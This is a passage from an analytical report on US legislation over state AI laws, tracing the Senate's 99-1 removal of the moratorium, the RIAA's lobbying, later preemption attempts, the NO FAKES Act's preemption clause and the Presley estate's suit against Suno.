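Cruz spoke on the Senate floor at 4:04 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July. The roll call began five minutes later, and at 4:24 the Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment, number 2814, 99 to 1, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Cruz voted for it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote against removing the moratorium. He was also a sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, the bill the RIAA most wanted passed.

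The margin exaggerates how strongly the Senate opposed the provision. On Monday morning the Republicans still seemed to have enough votes to keep it, and most of them changed sides only after they had lost Blackburn and Collins and given up on Trump. Some had objections of their own. Axios reported in *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) that Republican opponents valued their states' AI laws and worried about their broadband grants. Cruz had given senators from rural states another reason to dislike the moratorium by tying it to broadband money.

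### How much music mattered to Blackburn

Music probably had a lot to do with Blackburn's opposition to the moratorium. She spoke against it at the hearing in May, before the House voted, because of the ELVIS Act, although Music Business Worldwide describes her as an early supporter of the provision. Her private offer to Cruz would have exempted the act. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, published a week after the vote, Blackburn (2025) gave it as her first example of a state law worth keeping. She also had political reasons to care, since Nashville's music business is an important constituency in Tennessee and she announced in August that she was running for governor.

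It is less clear that music made Blackburn abandon the deal. The agreed text protected voice laws at least on paper, and she had been willing to accept it on Sunday. The warning that it would fail to protect the ELVIS Act may have changed her mind on Monday. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that opponents pointed to a loophole that they said would strip Tennessee of its protections for "kids and artists". But that warning came mostly from technology-policy and consumer groups, who emphasized children at least as much as artists. Chow's TIME profile, *Marsha Blackburn* (2025), reports that the criticism before her withdrawal came especially from child-safety campaigners.

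Republican staff and lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the reversal, and a lobbyist at the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risk, broadly agreed. But much of the detail comes from Bannon and Davis themselves, and Blackburn's office disputes that Bannon persuaded her. Their campaign may explain why other Republicans gave way better than it explains Blackburn's decision, since she had opposed the moratorium for weeks and needed little persuading.

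Cruz blamed "outside interests", which he said had opposed an agreement that protected children and "the rights of creative artists". The phrase could include the songwriters and the performers' unions, but he did not say so. He named China, the governor of California, a teachers' union leader, transgender groups and the radical left as the moratorium's enemies, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. His list is a poor guide to who was responsible because it left out the Republican governors and Bannon, who had done him more damage. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) barely mentions music and attributes the ban's defeat to a campaign by conservatives who distrust large technology companies.

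Most likely, Tennessee's musicians gave Blackburn a reason to oppose the moratorium early, when few other Republican senators did, and child-safety groups and populists made it very hard for her to accept a compromise.

### What the RIAA did

The RIAA does not appear to have commented publicly on the moratorium until after the Senate had rejected it on 1 July. In a statement later that day, Glazier applauded Blackburn and Cantwell for protecting "artists and rightsholders" and said that federal and state governments "both have a critical role to play" (RIAA, 2025). He called the vote a dismissal of the "zero-sum game thinking from some tech companies", much the same phrase he had used about Midjourney three weeks before. Limiting the criticism to "some" companies was prudent because he needed the support of many technology companies for the NO FAKES Act.

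He did not name the ELVIS Act or any other state law; the reporter made the connection to the Act in Complete Music Update's *Music industry welcomes removal of AI regulation moratorium* (2025). The public warnings that the moratorium threatened the Act had come from Klobuchar, Blackburn, Cantwell, Skrmetti and the advocacy groups. The RIAA had more at stake than most of them, because the Act allows labels to sue.

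The RIAA had the means to lobby against the moratorium in private and may have done so. It spent $1.9 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). That was much less than Meta's $5.8 million, but more than OpenAI and Anthropic spent combined. Axios lists the RIAA's lobbying subjects as copyright, AI, intellectual property, trade agreements and the NO FAKES Act. It does not include the budget bill, which it does list among Anthropic's subjects.

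That omission proves little, since Axios was summarising a dozen companies and trade groups in a few lines each. Lobbyists can also describe their work in general terms. The RIAA's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the same quarter a year later lists "Issues regarding artificial intelligence", which could cover almost any AI issue. The spending total is no more helpful. The RIAA spent about $2.1 million on its in-house lobbyists in the first quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, a site that summarises lobbying disclosures. Its spending therefore seems to have fallen slightly in the quarter when the moratorium came before Congress.

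One major label, apparently Universal Music Group, did report lobbying on the budget bill, H.R. 1. The *Lobbying Report* (2025), which Amy Isbell signed on 21 July, does not specify which part of the bill. Universal could have been interested in the HITS Act, a tax break for recordings that was also in the bill and that the Recording Academy celebrated alongside the moratorium's removal. However, Isbell listed H.R. 1 under arts, communications and copyright, not taxation, where her only entry was about taxes on digital services. This makes the moratorium a somewhat likelier subject than the tax break, but the report does not show what she told Congress about it, and she was reporting for one company, not for the RIAA.

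## The RIAA and federal preemption from July 2025 to December 2026

After the Senate vote of 1 July 2025, the moratorium's supporters looked for other ways to override state AI laws. Republicans in Congress tried to put a new version into that year's defence bill, President Trump signed an executive order in December, and the White House asked Congress for a national standard in March 2026. None of this had produced a statute by 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The RIAA said very little about these efforts and concentrated on the NO FAKES Act, which would itself preempt some state laws.

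### Three more attempts

In November 2025 the Artist Rights Institute's *@ArtistRights Institute Newsletter 11/17/25* (2025) warned musicians that Cruz and House Republican leaders wanted to add the moratorium to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year. It named the ELVIS Act as "a prime example" of the laws that states would have to stop enforcing for five or ten years. This was a guess based on the earlier texts, because the sponsors had not yet settled the new wording. They would probably have had to write something narrower, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Democratic senator Brian Schatz had already promised to block the moratorium.

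The attempt failed. *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech*, published by the American Economic Liberties Project on 12 December 2025, attributed this to Republican leaders in Congress, who had "failed to go along" with the administration's plan.

Trump had signed his executive order the day before. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one worked indirectly. Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to withhold some BEAD money from states with "onerous" AI laws, much as Cruz had proposed. He also told White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) lists the subjects that the draft bill had to leave to the states: child safety, data centres, state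 governments' own use of AI, and other topics to be decided later. Voice and likeness laws are not on the list. The order said that federal legislation should ensure "copyrights are respected", but copyright does not cover a voice.

Even so, the order posed little threat to the ELVIS Act. Gibson Dunn thought the task force would probably lose even against the most significant state AI laws, because no existing federal law displaces them and they do not discriminate against companies from other states. Both points also apply to the ELVIS Act. The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state rules that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". That request was aimed at Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and it is hard to see how the commission's explanation would apply to a fake song. The commission sought comments on a draft in July 2026.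 By then, Colorado had replaced its law, before any court ruled on the suits against it.

The White House's legislative framework of 20 March 2026 was more ambiguous. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) quotes its request that Congress preempt state AI laws "that impose undue burdens". This wording resembles the burden test in the Blackburn-Cruz revision and would leave the same doubt about the ELVIS Act. But the framework also recommended that Congress consider a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas, with exceptions for parody, news reporting and other protected expression. The recommendation does not specify what should happen to existing state laws. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues described the framework as short on details in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

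The RIAA does not appear to have commented on the defence bill, the executive order or, when it was released, the framework, although the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, welcomed the framework the same day. In May, however, the RIAA (2026) began to cite the framework as an endorsement, with Glazier pointing out that it recommended the NO FAKES Act. A month later, the RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) quoted the framework's passage on digital replicas in full. Neither statement mentioned that the framework also asked Congress to override state AI laws.

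The RIAA's lobbying disclosures are consistent with this narrow focus. Its *Lobbying Report* of 17 July 2026 lists both versions of the NO FAKES Act, the TRAIN Act and the CLEAR Act, but no general preemption bill. It also shows that the RIAA lobbied the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The head of that office was one of the two advisers whom Trump had told to draft the preemption bill, so the RIAA had a chance to raise the state voice laws there, though the report does not show whether it did.

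At the end of November 2026, the leading preemption bill was the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It is much narrower than the moratorium. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but states could keep generally applicable laws and rules for people who use AI. The ELVIS Act covers none of those three subjects. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, and Trahan wants the bill to set a floor, which would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one.

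### What the NO FAKES Act would preempt

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) keeps the preemption clause of the U.S. Senate's 2025 text almost word for word. The clause would override any ground for a lawsuit under state law that protects a person's voice and visual likeness "in connection with a digital replica" in "an expressive work", such as a song or a film. It then spares three groups of claims:

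- claims about digital replicas under state statutes or common law that existed on 2 January 2025;
- claims under state statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whatever their date;
- claims that existed on 2 January 2025 against suppliers of products or services capable of making digital replicas.

The ELVIS Act had been in force for six months by the cut-off date, so the Nashville singer could still use it against the fan who released a song in her cloned voice and against the website that sold him the clone. Donaldson (2026) also concludes that the Act would survive, in a law firm's summary titled *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*. The clause spares claims "regarding" a digital replica. That wording is broad enough to cover a suit over a cloned song, so it should not matter that Tennessee's statute refers to a "simulation" of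 a voice instead.

The exemption for existing state laws does not cover newer ones, including any passed between the cut-off date of 2 January 2025 and the bill's enactment. If Maryland and North Carolina, for example, still had no right of publicity on the cut-off date, they could no longer give singers a state claim over cloned songs. They could still regulate human impersonators, because a digital replica has to be computer-generated. They could probably also regulate replicas in ordinary advertisements, though that depends on the meaning of "expressive work", which the 2025 text does not define. Tennessee would face a similar limit if it strengthened the ELVIS Act, since any claim added by amendment would not have existed on the cut-off date.

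The bill's supporters have sometimes described the clause as broader than it is. In 2025 Senator Amy Klobuchar's office wrote in *Klobuchar, Coons, Blackburn, and Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan NO FAKES Act* that the bill would "largely preempt" state laws. Donaldson's phrase, "future state laws", is more accurate, but it omits laws already passed since the cut-off date. The RIAA's promise of "one national rule" is also an exaggeration, because the older state laws would remain in force alongside the federal right. A streaming service might satisfy the federal takedown rules and still face a claim under Tennessee's Act. NetChoice, a technology trade group, complained that the bill "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised", according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

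### Whether the RIAA was consistent

The RIAA opposed the moratorium but backed the NO FAKES Act, which would also override state law. It could defend this apparent inconsistency by arguing that the moratorium would have removed state protections, while the NO FAKES Act would replace them with federal ones. The Human Artistry Campaign had made the same distinction in its letter of May 2025.

The defence works well for people whose states already protected them on the cut-off date. The Nashville singer would keep her claim under the ELVIS Act and gain a federal one, whereas the moratorium would have given her nothing. A singer in a state with no voice law would gain even more, because a federal right she can use now is worth more to her than the possibility that her legislature will act one day.

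It works less well for the states themselves. In spring 2024 Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act, which created new claims over cloned songs. The clause would forbid other states to do the same. Had Congress passed it a year earlier, with a cut-off of 2 January 2024, it would have overridden Tennessee's new claims before anybody could use them. The RIAA had called on other states to follow Tennessee, and when Glazier welcomed the Senate's vote in July 2025, he said the states had "a critical role" in protecting creators. Under the clause, that role would mostly be to enforce the laws they had by January 2025.

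The federal right is also narrower than Tennessee's in some ways, and states could not add stronger rules for cloned songs. Congress could allow them to by making the NO FAKES Act a floor, as Trahan proposes for the FRONTIER Act, but platforms would then face a new set of rules whenever a state went further. The RIAA has chosen the preemptive version, which technology companies are more likely to accept.

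On balance, the RIAA's two positions are compatible if its aim is to protect artists and labels. The clause would override any state claims over cloned songs created since 2 January 2025, but the people who lost those claims would have a federal right instead. The positions are much harder to reconcile if the aim is to defend the states' right to legislate.

The RIAA may face a harder choice if Congress combines the NO FAKES Act with broader preemption. Blackburn was negotiating such a package with the White House in June 2026. Her spokesperson told Roll Call that it would include the NO FAKES Act, children's online safety rules and age verification, in return for preemption in limited areas. The RIAA might have to decide whether to accept the loss of other state AI laws, including those on training data that the Human Artistry Campaign had defended, in exchange for a federal voice right.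 It has not said publicly what it would do.

### The bill's progress in 2026

Coons, Blackburn and their co-sponsors introduced a revised NO FAKES Act on 20 May 2026. Its supporters included Spotify and the picture agency Getty. Labels and artists' groups quarrelled that year over AI licensing deals, but the actors' union SAG-AFTRA still campaigned for the bill, with an open letter that had more than 16,000 signatures.

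The revision was partly a response to complaints about free speech. Under the 2025 text, an uploader whose material was wrongly removed had to sue the complainant within 14 days before the platform could safely restore it. Under the new text, the uploader can send a counter-notice, and the platform may restore the material after 14 days unless the complainant sues. The uploader must sign before a notary and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, which NetChoice called "unworkable". Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice or counter-notice could owe at least $25,000.

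The revision also helps labels by stating expressly that companies supplying recordings to streaming services can be liable for unauthorised replicas. A company would be liable only if it knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the singer had not agreed, and it could escape liability by removing the song promptly once it found out.

On 18 June the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote, though four senators, including Cruz, raised concerns, mostly about speech. Mike Lee, a Republican, feared that the bill might "inadvertently chill free speech". Alex Padilla, a Democrat, thought it much improved but wanted obligations better suited to streaming services, game developers and smaller platforms. Glazier said he looked forward to the bill becoming law later in the year. The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up its version by 22 June, according to Donaldson.

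Blackburn tried to pass the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Cruz blocked it. He objected on free speech grounds, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relies on Politico's reporting. He questioned whether the bill might cover satire from sites like *The Onion* or AI-generated images like those Trump shares. "I am happy to work with you," he told Blackburn. "But at least as of now, I object."

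Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and targeted scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Coons argued that the Senate had already done the necessary work through hearings, technical advice and committee revisions. He called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

Cruz's example of *The Onion* is weak as evidence that a court would hold the site liable, because the bill exempts satire and parody, but it is stronger as a warning about platforms. A platform that receives a complaint can avoid risk by removing the material, so it may remove satire that a court would have allowed. The counter-notice reduces this problem, but a topical joke can lose its relevance during two weeks offline.

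Cruz, who had tried to suspend state AI laws, was now holding up a federal replacement for some of them, and concern about speech may not have been his only motive. Raw Story describes his objection as part of the feud that began when Blackburn abandoned their deal on the moratorium. Cruz had also told Trump over the summer that Blackburn's wider package had no realistic path through the Senate.

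The RIAA's list of press releases up to 21 October contains no response to the block. The Senate does not appear to have passed the bill since. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it without Thom Tillis, who is retiring.

### The Presley estate's suit against Suno

While the federal bill was stalled, a prominent lawsuit began to test the ELVIS Act. On 6 November 2026, Elvis Presley Enterprises and other owners of Presley's rights sued Suno, whose AI generates songs from written prompts. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that they filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They accuse Suno of violating the ELVIS Act and infringing copyright, and supplied nearly 50 recorded examples. They want damages,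 an injunction, and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in Suno's datasets.

Suno responded that it does not allow prompts naming particular artists or songs and that it screens user uploads, which could help it under the ELVIS Act. As a general music generator, it probably also falls outside the Act's provision on cloning tools. The plaintiffs may have a stronger claim under the provision on making a voice available to the public, but they would have to prove that Suno knew it had no authorisation, and Suno may argue that its users made the songs. The suit is a month old, and no ruling on these questions has emerged.

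If the House moratorium had become law, Suno could also have argued that no court could apply Tennessee's statute to an AI system until 2035, though it was unclear whether the ban covered private suits. The copyright claims would have gone ahead either way, because they arise under federal law.

The NO FAKES Act would probably not help Elvis Presley's estate much. Its federal right lasts for ten years after a person's death unless the heirs renew it in time, and the registration procedure that the Senate committee added covers only people who died in the ten years before enactment. Presley died in 1977, so his estate would still need Tennessee's ELVIS Act to protect his voice.
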